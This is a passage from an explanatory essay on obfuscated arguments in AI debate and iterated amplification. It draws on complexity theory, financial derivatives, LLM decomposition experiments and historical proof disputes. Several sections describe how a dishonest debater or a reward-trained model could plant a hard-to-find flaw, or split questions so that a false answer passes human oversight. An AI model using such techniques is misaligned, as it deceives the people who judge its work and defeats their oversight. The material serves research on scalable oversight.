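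Stalling uses up the judge's patience. Kovařík and Carey studied stalling in a simplified debate where the world is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Each argument truthfully reveals one number, and the judge stops listening after a fixed number of arguments. Suppose the right answer is 1 and the dishonest debater is defending 0. The answer becomes 0 if one number, *x*, is exactly 1, unless another number, *y*, is also exactly 1. The judge ignores both possibilities at first because each is extremely unlikely.

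In this case, however, both numbers are 1. When the dishonest debater reveals *x*, the judge's estimate drops to 0, and the honest debater has to use an argument to reveal *y* and restore the estimate. The passport objection in the holiday debate similarly sounded decisive until the other side mentioned expedited passports. If a question has many such pairs, or problems that each take several arguments to answer, the honest debater can run out of time answering them.

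Kovařík and Carey also described "unfair questions", which are harder to argue from one side than from the other. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if ten facts are all true, and they are. The honest debater has to reveal all ten, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. If the judge starts out thinking that each fact is as likely to be false as true, then after nine have been revealed the judge is still only 50% sure that the answer is "yes".

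The debaters in this model know every number, so the honest one always knows the right reply and can only run out of time to give it. Kovařík and Carey proved that the debate reaches the truth if each side can make enough arguments to reveal everything the question depends on. With an obfuscated argument, however, the honest debater does not know which step to attack, so extra rounds help little unless there are enough to search most of the tree.

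## What does complexity theory say about the problem?

Complexity theory can measure how much an honest debater loses by not knowing which step to attack. A debater with unlimited computation always knows, which lets debate settle an enormous range of questions. Debate seems unable to settle most of them once the debaters' computation is limited.

### From PSPACE to NEXP, and down to MA

Irving and colleagues' 2018 theorem covers PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof is short because every PSPACE problem is equivalent to a game in which two players take turns choosing values and a simple rule decides who wins. The theorem is about algorithms, and it applies to a human judge only by analogy, with the judge treated as an algorithm.

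Barnes and Christiano extended the result to NEXP by adding cross-examination. NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proofs may be exponentially long. Suppose a short program lists 2<sup>100</sup> conditions, each about three yes-or-no variables, and a debater claims that some choice of values satisfies them all. Nobody could write all the values down, so the judge asks three separate copies of the debater for one value each.

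No copy sees the others' questions, so the copies can't tailor their answers to a particular condition. Together they behave like a fixed table of values. If the claim is false, every such table breaks at least one condition. An opponent with unlimited computation can point out a broken condition, and the judge only has to check three values.

This suggested that debate could support any conclusion with an argument that a person could follow step by step, even an exponentially long one. Barnes and Christiano expected real debaters to have limited computation, but hoped that models could represent such arguments compactly and unpack only the disputed parts for the judge. After the physics debates, they called this hope "overly optimistic". They concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in MA.

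MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power but may lie, sends one proof. Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using randomness and accepting a small chance of error. MA contains NP, where the checker uses no randomness, and many complexity theorists suspect that the two classes are equal.

Barnes and Christiano presented the conclusion about MA as part of an analogy, without proof. But a short argument shows why debate can't settle questions outside MA if the honest debater's strategy is a known program that runs in polynomial time. Merlin sends Arthur a second program, for the debater who defends the claim. Arthur runs the debate between the two programs, judges it himself, and accepts the claim if its defender wins. If the claim is true, Merlin can send a program that wins. If it is false, the known program beats whatever Merlin sends. Arthur needs only one message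 from Merlin to settle the question, so the question is in MA.

Debate could still help people verify arguments too large for them to understand unaided. But Barnes and Christiano thought these arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that PSPACE was ever a good guide. An AI system is a computer, so however capable it becomes, it is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of even NP problems. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. They also point out that training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists. They constructed problems that two opposing debaters cannot learn to answer correctly, but that two cooperating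 debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

### Short for the machine, long for the person

Complexity classes are also too coarse to measure the human effort that debate is supposed to save. Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* therefore measures this effort by counting questions to the human-judgment oracle. In one example, the instructions for reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn are to find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest statistically. A computer can do the statistics, but a person has to judge whether a flaw is "clear". Brown-Cohen and Irving treat the instructions as a program that consults the oracle whenever it needs such a judgment.

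Brown-Cohen and Irving use the extended Church–Turing thesis to argue that an AI system's reasoning should break down into steps that people can judge. The thesis holds that an ordinary computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and the AI's reasoning are both computations, so a version of the reasoning that people can check should be only polynomially longer.

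But a polynomial slowdown can still make the argument useless. If it cubes the number of steps, a million steps for the AI become 10<sup>18</sup> steps for a person, which is too many for the AI to write out. This could easily happen with a language model, because training can compress an enormous amount of text into quick rules of thumb. The model then answers in moments, while a justification that a person could check might be as long as the training data.

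Brown-Cohen and Irving represent the AI's learned judgment with a second oracle. It can answer every question that the human-judgment oracle can answer, and some others, but it may also return "don't know". A longer series of steps that use only human judgment can replace any answer it does give.

Suppose the caffeine review needs 1,000 judgments that the AI makes instantly, and each takes 1,000 steps to justify to a person. The full justification has a million steps. In a recursive debate, one debater writes out the 1,000 judgments, the other disputes one of them, and the first then writes out only the 1,000 steps behind that judgment. The debate needs 2,000 steps instead of a million. With a third level of the same size, it would need 3,000 instead of a billion.

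An obfuscated argument removes this reduction in steps. The dishonest debater builds the review from 1,000 questions that even the AI's oracle can't answer, and gives a definite answer to each, one of which is wrong. The honest debater must then expand all 1,000, which brings the total back to a million steps.

### Cost relative to the opponent

Developers would usually train both debaters with similar resources, so good debate rules shouldn't require the honest one to do vastly more work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized this requirement in their 2025 paper by measuring how much computation the honest debater needs relative to its opponent. The honest strategy is a small circuit, in effect a short program, that may call the opponent's strategy as a subroutine. If it makes 50 calls, it needs roughly 50 times as much computation as the opponent, however capable the opponent is.

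With this measure, theorists don't have to say how hard any subproblem is. The honest debater can solve any subproblem the opponent can, by calling the opponent, and the rules must let the honest debater win without solving the ones the opponent can't.

Ordinary recursive debate fails this test on the factoring example, because calling a program that only lists intervals doesn't help the honest debater find a factor. UK AISI's alignment team describes the general problem in its research agenda as "honesty can be intractably harder than deception in some debate games".

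Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call a decomposition provable for a class of models if a single model in the class can correctly answer every subquestion on nearly all inputs. An honest debater defending a true claim must find a provable decomposition. A dishonest debater can also use subquestions that no model in the class can answer, so the rules must work against dishonest arguments with either kind of decomposition.

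### Why the results must hold for any oracle

A result relativises if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. Results about debate need this property because the human judge is an oracle in these models.

A result about proofs with only one prover lacks this property. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover answers a weak checker's questions. Adi Shamir proved that such a prover, without an opponent, can convince a polynomial-time checker of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. If this worked with human judgment, debate would not need a second debater.

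Shamir's method turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). These expressions also have values at other numbers. For example, at *x* = 2 and *y* = 5, the first is 10 and the second is −3. The checker asks for values at randomly chosen numbers, which will almost certainly expose a false claim.

The method fails if the formula includes a human judgment, such as whether a passage in a contract is misleading. A computer stores the passage as a string of zeros and ones. The checker would replace some of these with numbers like 17, and no one could read the result. Li and colleagues remark that such methods would essentially require the ability to "read the code" of human judgment.

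Hartmanis, Håstad and colleagues (1992) proved that the failure is general. For almost all oracles, some PSPACE problems cannot be checked with a single prover. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan later ruled out efficient single-prover checking for computations with oracles in general. *How to Avoid Debate* gives the intuition that if the result depends on every answer from a random oracle, the checker has to repeat every question and saves no work.

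The PSPACE theorem for debate does relativise, because the debaters take turns choosing values in the same way whether or not the judge consults an oracle before deciding who won. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) offers an alternative that needs no honest opponent. The oracle digitally signs each answer, which lets a single prover convince a checker who does much less work than the original computation required.

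Signatures save the checker's time, but if the oracle is a human expert, that expert must still give and sign every answer the computation uses. In a debate, the debaters predict nearly all of the answers, and the expert gives only a few.

Adding a second debater compensates for our inability to inspect how human judgment works, but not for the debaters' own limits, because the honest debater still has to find the flaw in the other's argument.

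### A flaw that must exist

If an argument reaches a false conclusion, at least one of its steps must be wrong, and the judge can recognise a wrong step once somebody points to it. In complexity theory, a total search problem is the task of finding something that always exists and is easy to recognise, and TFNP is the class of these problems. Factoring is in TFNP because every whole number greater than 1 has prime factors, and multiplying them together confirms the answer.

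Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2017), in *Towards a Unified Complexity Theory of Total Functions*, defined a total search problem called Wrong Proof, which closely resembles the honest debater's task. A small circuit takes a line number and produces that line of a proof and the numbers of the earlier lines that are supposed to justify it. If line numbers are 100 bits long, the proof has 2<sup>100</sup> lines. Two of these lines contradict each other. Valid rules of deduction never lead to a contradiction, so at least one line doesn't follow from the lines it cites. The problem is to find such a line.

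A dishonest debater can similarly produce any part of an enormous tree on request without ever writing out the whole tree. The honest debater's proof supplies the contradiction. In the factoring example, the dishonest debater argues that the number is prime, and the honest debater proves that it isn't. Joining the two arguments gives a proof that contradicts itself, and since the honest part is sound, the wrong line must be in the dishonest part.

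Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed that Wrong Proof is at least as hard as every problem in five well-known subclasses of TFNP. One of these is based on the pigeonhole principle, that two pigeons must share a hole if there are more pigeons than holes. It includes finding two inputs that give the same output from a cryptographic hash function. Goldberg and Papadimitriou add that factoring can also be turned into a Wrong Proof problem. A quick way to find the error in every such proof would therefore break much of modern cryptography.

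Errors in a proof can be hard to find even in very simple logic. *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (2024) shows how to construct a flawed proof in resolution, a system with only a few rules of deduction. Each line either states something harmless or states a contradiction and cites an earlier line for it. The last line states the contradiction, so following the citations back eventually leads to a line that states it without a valid source. Such lines are the only errors. But in a proof of 2<sup>100</sup> lines, the chain of citations may be far too long to follow, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

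There is also a limit on how hard the search can be. Goldberg and Papadimitriou cite Nimrod Megiddo's result that no TFNP problem is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP, unless NP equals co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. If flaws were that hard to find, they could serve as short proofs that certain puzzles have no solution, and most theorists doubt that such proofs always exist.

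Researchers working on debate do not appear to have published this connection, so the comparison is only an observation. Li and colleagues don't mention total search problems, and neither does UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, which lists open questions about debate and related schemes. A program can check each line of the proof in a Wrong Proof problem, but a person has to check some steps in a debate. The hardness results also show only that some proofs have errors that are hard to find, while a dishonest debater must be able to produce such proofs easily for the question being debated.

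Hubáček and colleagues showed that if some NP problem is hard in typical cases, then some total search problem is too. This partly answers the last objection, but nobody has shown how to turn such problems into plausible claims about icebergs or contracts.

One reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggested that in many subjects it may be hard to spread an error thinly over many steps, because a lie would soon lead to a contradiction. A reply described a milder kind of obfuscation as common, in which a debater gives the best answer found so far, knowing that more work would produce a better one. An opponent with more computing power can usually beat that answer. Factoring is different because there are no useful partial results, so a little more work gains almost nothing.

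### Hiding bad mortgages

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) uses a construction from finance to show how someone can deliberately hide a flaw in a large structure that everybody can inspect. The paper studies derivatives, which are contracts whose payments depend on other assets. One kind, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), pays out of a pool of loans such as mortgages. Mixing many mortgages is supposed to protect buyers, because no single pool should contain too many bad ones.

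Boing Boing's *complex derivatives* (2009) retold an example from the paper in which a seller builds 1,000 CDOs, each containing 30 of 1,000 classes of mortgage, and knows that some classes are bad. If 100 classes are bad and the seller mixes them at random, a CDO will contain three bad classes on average, and fewer than one CDO in 2,000 will contain ten or more. A dishonest seller could instead put ten bad classes into each of 50 CDOs, making them much riskier than they look, and spread the rest over the other 950.

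A buyer who knew which classes were bad would notice the tampering at once, but any other buyer would have to look for a group of CDOs that share unusually many classes. In graph theory terms, each CDO and each class is a point, and a line joins each CDO to every class it contains. The tampered CDOs and the bad classes form a "planted" dense subgraph, a set of points with more lines between them than chance would produce, which the seller has placed inside an otherwise random pattern. The buyer can't try every possible set of bad classes, because there are about 10<sup>139</sup> ways to choose 100 classes out of 1,000. For large enough cases, researchers know of no efficient method that would always work.

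Arora and colleagues concluded that derivatives can increase the cost of unequal information, because a buyer can read every contract and still not know what the seller knows. Economists had usually expected derivatives to reduce this cost.

The buyer is more like the judge than the honest debater, because the buyer doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The seller also knows where the bad classes are, whereas neither debater knows where the flaw in an obfuscated argument is. But a dishonest debater could plant a flaw in the same way, and the honest debater would find it just as hard to locate as one that neither of them knew about.

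### Which assumptions still hold?

The derivatives example, like the factoring one, rests on an unproven assumption. It assumes that a planted dense subgraph is hard to detect in a random graph. Roughly, this must hold for the graphs a seller would really produce. *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* (2009) stresses that worst-case hardness is not enough, since a few exceptionally hard graphs would be of little use to the seller.

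In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had used to argue that particular problems are hard. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions, each involving three variables, can all be satisfied at once. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The 2^o(n) in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

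An algorithm can meet that description and still be too slow to use. For example, an algorithm with a running time of 2<sup>*n*/log<sub>2</sub> *n*</sup> would refute the hypothesis, but it would take about 2<sup>50,000</sup> steps for a million variables. P versus NP remains open, so there may still be no polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT.

The refutation doesn't by itself make factoring easier. The best published factoring methods were already faster than exponential, with an exponent that grows roughly as the cube root of the number's length. Rewriting a factoring problem as 3-SAT also produces a formula longer than the original number. To beat the existing methods, a 3-SAT algorithm would have to be far faster than the refutation requires. RSA-2048 was still unbroken more than a month after the refutation.

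The assumption about planted subgraphs also survives, since it rules out only polynomial-time detection. However, some related evidence has been lost. In 2017, Pasin Manurangsi proved that even roughly approximating the densest subgraph of a given size is hard in the worst case, but his proof relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Arora and colleagues made their assumption years earlier, without relying on that result.

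A proof that P equals NP, with a practical algorithm, would defeat both constructions. It would also let an honest debater find the flaw in any argument whose steps a known program can check. It would not help with steps that only the human-judgment oracle can check, because Li and colleagues' limit on checkers comes from counting questions, so it holds however fast the checker computes. A debater could get around that limit only with a program that predicts the human answers. A trained model is such a program, but its prediction may be wrong on the flawed step.

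## Does the same problem arise when tasks are broken down without a debate?

Barnes and Christiano thought that obfuscated arguments might limit iterated amplification as well as debate. Amplification has no debater trying to mislead, but a person or a model can still split a question into subquestions that no copy of the model can answer, and training can then teach the model a wrong answer.

### How a bad split enters training

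The person asks one subquestion at a time and can use the last reply to choose the next one. After a fixed number of subquestions, the person answers the original question. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines the replies. That model then helped produce the training data.

The main model learns only from pairs of questions and final answers, so it may solve problems in a completely different way. Christiano and colleagues saw this as useful, because considering a problem as a whole can be much more efficient. But if a bad split leads to a wrong answer, the main model learns the answer without the split that caused it. In the next round, its copies may repeat that answer when somebody asks a harder question.

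The ideal behind amplification is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Barnes explained to Filan that in HCH, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. For the holiday question, one copy might look up flight prices, another climates, and a third travel restrictions. The hope is that if everyone in this tree of people tries to give a good answer, the tree as a whole will give one too.

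Supervising a model by breaking down tasks relies on the factored cognition hypothesis. In Barnes and Christiano's version, much of what a model has learned has a supporting argument, perhaps a very long one, in which a person can understand every step. They consider this roughly equivalent to a large HCH tree being able to compute the answer. But the hypothesis is only that a sound tree exists. To supervise a model, people also have to find that tree and distinguish it from unsound ones.

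### Honest guesses that add up to a false answer

Suppose a person wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime, so they divide the range up to its square root into 1,024 intervals and ask whether each one contains a factor. This is a valid way to split the question, but exactly one interval contains a factor, and as far as the model can tell, each is equally likely to be the one.

For each interval, "no" has a 99.9% chance of being right, so a model trained to be accurate will say "no" every time. That answer will be correct for 1,023 of the 1,024 intervals. The person sees 1,024 confident answers and wrongly concludes that RSA-2048 is prime.

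Training could lead to the same result in stages. The model first learns about intervals short enough to check by division, where the answer is practically always "no". The person then answers questions about intervals twice as long by asking about each half, and two answers of "no" give another "no". After about a thousand doublings, one interval covers the whole range. At every length, the model is wrong about a single interval:

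| Intervals covering the range | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |

A developer who tested the model on short intervals would find it almost perfect.

Letting copies say "don't know" when they are less than 99% sure wouldn't help much, because they are 99.9% sure of each answer. If they gave probabilities instead, a person who treated the intervals as independent would still put the chance that RSA-2048 is prime at about 37%. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the program that split the questions returned a question mark when the replies were inconsistent or inconclusive, but 1,024 answers of "no" are consistent with each other.

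A different split gives the right answer. The person could ask for the remainder when 2<sup>*N*−1</sup> is divided by *N*, which takes about 2,000 rounds of squaring a number and keeping the remainder. In one of the 2018 experiments, the model similarly learned to repeat a reshuffling of 64 items many times by doing half the repetitions and then the same number again. Copies of the model can answer every subquestion of this kind. Mathematicians already know which split to use for primality, but nobody may know which one to use for a transit system.

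### Telling a good tree from a bad one

A reader asked Barnes and Christiano how their finding affected amplification. Barnes replied that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition with questions that the model doesn't know how to answer. She wrote that people can't always distinguish a tree of questions that reaches a wrong answer this way from a good tree with the right answer "without unpacking the entire tree". She planned a longer post, but another reader later couldn't find it.

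Spot checks are even less useful here than in a debate that ends at a checkable leaf, because each of the 1,024 intervals contains roughly 2<sup>1014</sup> numbers, too many for anyone to search. Amplification also has no equivalent of the honest debater, who can warn a debate's judge that something is wrong. The person could try two different splits and get opposite answers, but would then know only that one of the trees contains a mistake.

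After Barnes and Christiano gave up hope of verifying arbitrarily long arguments, they came to think that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. Such an argument must either be small or stay correct unless it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument, so the factored cognition hypothesis could be true and still not be enough for supervision. This is one reason they became interested in ways to trust what a model has learned from data, such as imitative generalisation.

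### Small errors in long chains

Errors also accumulate when copies can answer every subquestion. In the 2018 experiments, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of depth, because each right answer depended on several right answers from the level below.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, worked out how rare errors have to be. In their model, a system checks the result of each step, tries again if the result fails, and keeps the first one that passes. If the system has to complete *N* steps with a probability of failure of at most *δ*, and cannot repair mistakes later, the share of accepted results that are wrong must be below

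1 − (1 − *δ*)<sup>1/*N*</sup>.

For a 95% chance of success, the error rate per step can be at most about 1 in 1,950 for 100 steps and 1 in 20,000 for 1,024 steps. Allowing more retries makes the system less likely to get stuck, but only a better check or a better model makes the accepted results more accurate.

Very long chains are possible if the steps are simple enough. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs that takes just over a million moves with 20 disks. Their system used separate calls to a language model for each move and kept sampling answers until one was a set number of votes ahead. If each call is right 99% of the time and all the wrong calls agree with each other, their formula gives about a 34% chance of making every move correctly with a lead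 of three votes, and about 99% with a lead of four.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. In the factoring example, "no" is the most likely answer even for the interval that contains the factor, so more votes would make the wrong answer more likely to win. Liu and colleagues' guarantee fails here too, because it requires a low error rate at every step and the model is almost always wrong about that interval. Meyerson and colleagues also had the steps in advance, and they call finding good decompositions automatically an open question.

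Checking results before combining them does help with ordinary mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of organising several AI agents. Agents that worked independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, but by only 4.4 when a central agent checked their work. Dividing the work raised performance by 81% over a single agent on a financial task that was easy to split, and lowered it by 70% on a planning task where each step depended on earlier ones.

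### When the split itself is wrong

*Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) tested whether splitting questions or answering the parts matters more. One model split a question that needed several facts, other models searched for each fact, and a fixed model wrote the final answer. With a small model doing the searches, replacing a small splitter with a much stronger one raised the share of exactly correct answers from 27.9% to 39.2%. Replacing the small searcher as well raised it only to 41.8%.

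In one case, the task was to identify the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. The stronger model split this into finding his father and then his father's mother, while the small model split it into finding his mother and then her parents. The searcher answered both of the small model's subquestions correctly, but the final answer was wrong.

This is almost the reverse of the factoring example, where the split is valid and one answer is false. It is also much easier to catch, because anyone who reads the first subquestion can see the mistake. Stronger models should make fewer such mistakes, but they can still split a question into subquestions they can't answer.

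In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model splits up a long input and calls further models to work on the pieces. The first attempt at a split affected the result, but the models often recovered from a wrong one. However, one of the models tested, Qwen3-Coder, did worse on average with more levels of recursion because it often made syntax errors, and more calls meant more failures. A syntax error tends to cause a visible failure, whereas a wrong "no" about an interval looks the same as a correct one.

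*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reports less recovery. When a model divided a task wrongly, each further step of reasoning compounded the mistake. Fixed templates for dividing tasks kept the subquestions closer to the original problem. Another partial remedy, which *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) lists as an advantage of recursion, is to discard the working for each subtask and return only its answer, so that mistakes in the working don't reach the rest of the system. Wrong answers are still passed on, however, and a person who sees only the answers has less information for finding the cause.

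### People judging one step at a time

People also have trouble with small trees. Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied factored cognition, had experts read Roger Ebert's film reviews and write claims about them that were almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The experts supported each claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge then saw only one step, without the rest of the argument or the review. An argument passed only if every step seemed likely to be valid.

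Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims. With two levels of support, 11 arguments passed, and 10 of those were for true claims. But the judges rejected the other 14 true claims, and overall accuracy was 69%. These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the results. With another setting, only 60% of the claims that passed were true.

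The researchers looked more closely at nine false claims that had passed and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited because of the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statements. The second expert could reply only with quotations, so they could not point out the gap.

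These arguments had only about four steps on average, and their flaws were not obfuscated, since an expert who had read the review could find them. The experiment still shows that a judge who evaluates each step separately can miss a flaw in how the steps fit together.

### Who chooses the subquestions?

Amplification requires someone to find a good way to break a question down before anyone knows the answer. People usually do this gradually, by asking a question, learning something from the answer, and using it to ask a better one. In a very rough model where each answer increases a person's understanding by 10%, ten questions would increase it 2.6-fold, and a hundred would increase it nearly 14,000-fold. A person in an HCH tree who has an hour can repeat this cycle only a limited number of times.

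The person could ask a copy which subquestion to ask next, but choosing the right one may be nearly as hard as solving the problem. The copy would also need to know what the person had already learned, which can be difficult to put in a message. Debate avoids much of this difficulty because a debater who already knows the answer can supply the argument, and the judge only has to follow it.

Christiano and colleagues suggested that a very sophisticated model might eventually choose the subquestions in amplification too. This would make it easier to find good ways to split a question, but would also give the model the same control over the argument's structure that a dishonest debater has.

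### Why would a model choose a bad split?

A debater defending a false answer gains by finding an obfuscated argument. Basic amplification does not reward this, because the main model only learns to predict the combined answer. Christiano and colleagues noted that developers would train each copy of the model solely to solve the problems it was given, so they would not need to manage the conflicting interests found in human organisations. Bad ways of splitting a task would then mostly be accidents, and probably rarer than in debate.

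Other versions could create an incentive. Christiano and colleagues expected that many important applications would use amplification to score a model's work and then train the model to get high scores. Suppose the person and the copies score a transit design by asking about its cost, usefulness and risk. Training would favour designs that did well on those questions, including designs with faults that the questions did not reveal. This could happen even if the model wasn't trying to hide anything.

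The incentive would be more direct if the model also chose the subquestions and developers rewarded it whenever the person accepted the result. Training would then reinforce any way of splitting questions that made answers look good, even if nobody could answer some of the subquestions. None of the language model experiments described here rewarded a model for getting a particular false answer accepted, so they provide evidence only about accidental errors.

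A model could also try to get people to accept a particular false answer by having one of its copies lie. But that copy could identify the false answer, so questioning it might reveal the lie. If the model instead split the question into intervals, each copy could honestly give its best guess, and the combined answer would still be false.

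## Have people faced arguments too complex to refute before?

People have often failed for years to refute a bad argument in mathematics, in court and in public debate. Few of these cases closely match an obfuscated argument, because usually the flaw was easy to find once somebody looked, or somebody knew where it was and kept quiet.

### Kempe's map colouring

In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake.

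Every such map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe set that country aside, assumed the rest of the map was already coloured, and looked for a way to free a colour for the missing country. The difficult case is a country whose five neighbours are, in order, blue, red, yellow, green and red. Kempe's method was to take a connected chain of countries in two colours and swap those colours along the whole chain, which never gives two neighbouring countries the same colour. He argued that one swap would turn the first red neighbour green and another would turn the second red neighbour yellow, leaving red free for the missing country.

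Each swap is safe on its own, but the first can change the colours that made the second safe. Making both swaps can therefore leave two neighbouring countries elsewhere on the map both red. A reader who checked each swap separately would have approved both, much as Ought's judges missed flaws in how the steps of an argument fitted together.

This flaw was easy to find. The proof was short, and in 1896 Charles de la Vallée-Poussin showed that its method fails on a map with only 15 regions. But Kempe believed his proof, and nobody had a reason to suspect it, because four colours are in fact enough. Heawood used the part of the argument that still held to prove that five colours suffice, and mathematicians again treated the four-colour claim as open.

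### A theorem with a counterexample and no visible mistake

A closer match is the dispute over a theorem about higher-dimensional algebraic structures, which Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published around 1990. In 1998, Carlos Simpson argued that its main result could not be true, but he could not show where their proof went wrong. Voevodsky recalled in 2014 that it was therefore unclear whether the mistake was in the proof or in Simpson's counterexample. Voevodsky remained sure of the theorem until 2013.

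Simpson was like the honest debater, and outsiders were like the judge. Each side had a technical argument, and one of the two had to contain an error. Other mathematicians avoided the theorem, and according to Voevodsky, nobody pressed its authors about it.

Still, nobody had hidden the flaw on purpose, and 15 years of disagreement don't show that finding it was infeasible, because few people were looking. Voevodsky's explanation was that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it is hard to check, comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. The experience helped persuade him that mathematicians should check proofs by computer.

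### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

A sound argument can also be too large to check. In 1611, Johannes Kepler proposed that equal spheres can't fill more than about 74% of space, the density of a grocer's stack of oranges, however they are packed. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. It had about 250 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer programs and data, which dealt with thousands of possible arrangements.

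The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of 12 referees to check Hales's proof. After about four years, the panel's head, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. An editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal still published a version of the proof in 2005. Mathematicians had faced a similar difficulty in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with computer calculations that nobody could check by hand.

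The referees had no opponent trying to mislead them, and Hales shared all his material with them. They were still in the same position as a judge who has checked many leaves of an argument tree but can't rule out a flaw in the rest.

Hales was not satisfied with 99% and started a project to produce a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic, which in practice requires a computer. The project finished in 2014, 16 years after the announcement. It confirmed the theorem, so the flaw that the referees could not rule out did not exist.

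### The abc dispute

The longest recent dispute about a proof concerns the abc conjecture. Take two whole numbers *a* and *b* with no common factor, let *c* be their sum, and let *d* be the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. Usually *d* is larger than *c*. For 4 + 9 = 13, the primes are 2, 3 and 13, so *d* is 78. An exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so *d* is only 30. The conjecture is that for every *ε* > 0, only finitely many such sums have *c* > *d*<sup>1+*ε*</sup>.

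In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four long papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They relied on inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which he had developed alone and which hardly anyone else understood. Within months, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that whoever claims a proof is responsible for convincing other mathematicians, who have no duty to work through it. But in a December 2014 report quoted by Motherboard, Mochizuki called nearly every other researcher in the field "a complete novice" who was not qualified to judge the theory.

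This meant that possible critics would have to spend years learning the theory before their objections counted. A workshop in Oxford in December 2015 ended with a few clues and no firm answers, according to Scientific American's *Biggest Mystery in Mathematics in Limbo after Cryptic Meeting*.

In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto to discuss the proof with Mochizuki. They left convinced that it failed at Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood him. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but most number theorists still regarded the conjecture as unproved.

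Critics who agreed that the proof was incomplete disagreed about why. Joshi (2025) argued in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* that Mochizuki had not shown that the many structures he needed to compare exist, but that Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that such structures can't exist.

A project called LANA then tried to translate the disputed part into a form that a computer can check. In its July 2026 report, the project identified a specific claim on which the final inequality depends. According to passages that a reader posted under Woit's *Various and Sundry* (2026), the project considered this claim "not manifestly false" but had no proof of it. In the report, the project also disputed part of Scholze and Stix's reasoning. Woit, a mathematical physicist who has followed the dispute for years, thought the gap was exactly where Scholze and Stix had put it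 in 2018 and concluded that the journal's refereeing had failed. Mochizuki has also begun formalising the theory. In his progress report, *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), he presents the work as a way of communicating the theory and includes skeletal code for the step leading to Corollary 3.12.

The critics did find a gap in Mochizuki's proof, but it took them six years. Getting agreement on whether he could fill it was harder. There is no good evidence that he meant to hide anything. The critics had no independent proof that his conclusion was false, and many of them expected the conjecture to be true.

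On 7 December 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture with the AI model Claude. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reported that their first release contained formal statements of the results and that the proofs would follow. A proof by another route would settle the conjecture but not the dispute over Mochizuki's argument. Similarly, Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem is still flawed even though the theorem is true.

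### The Gish gallop

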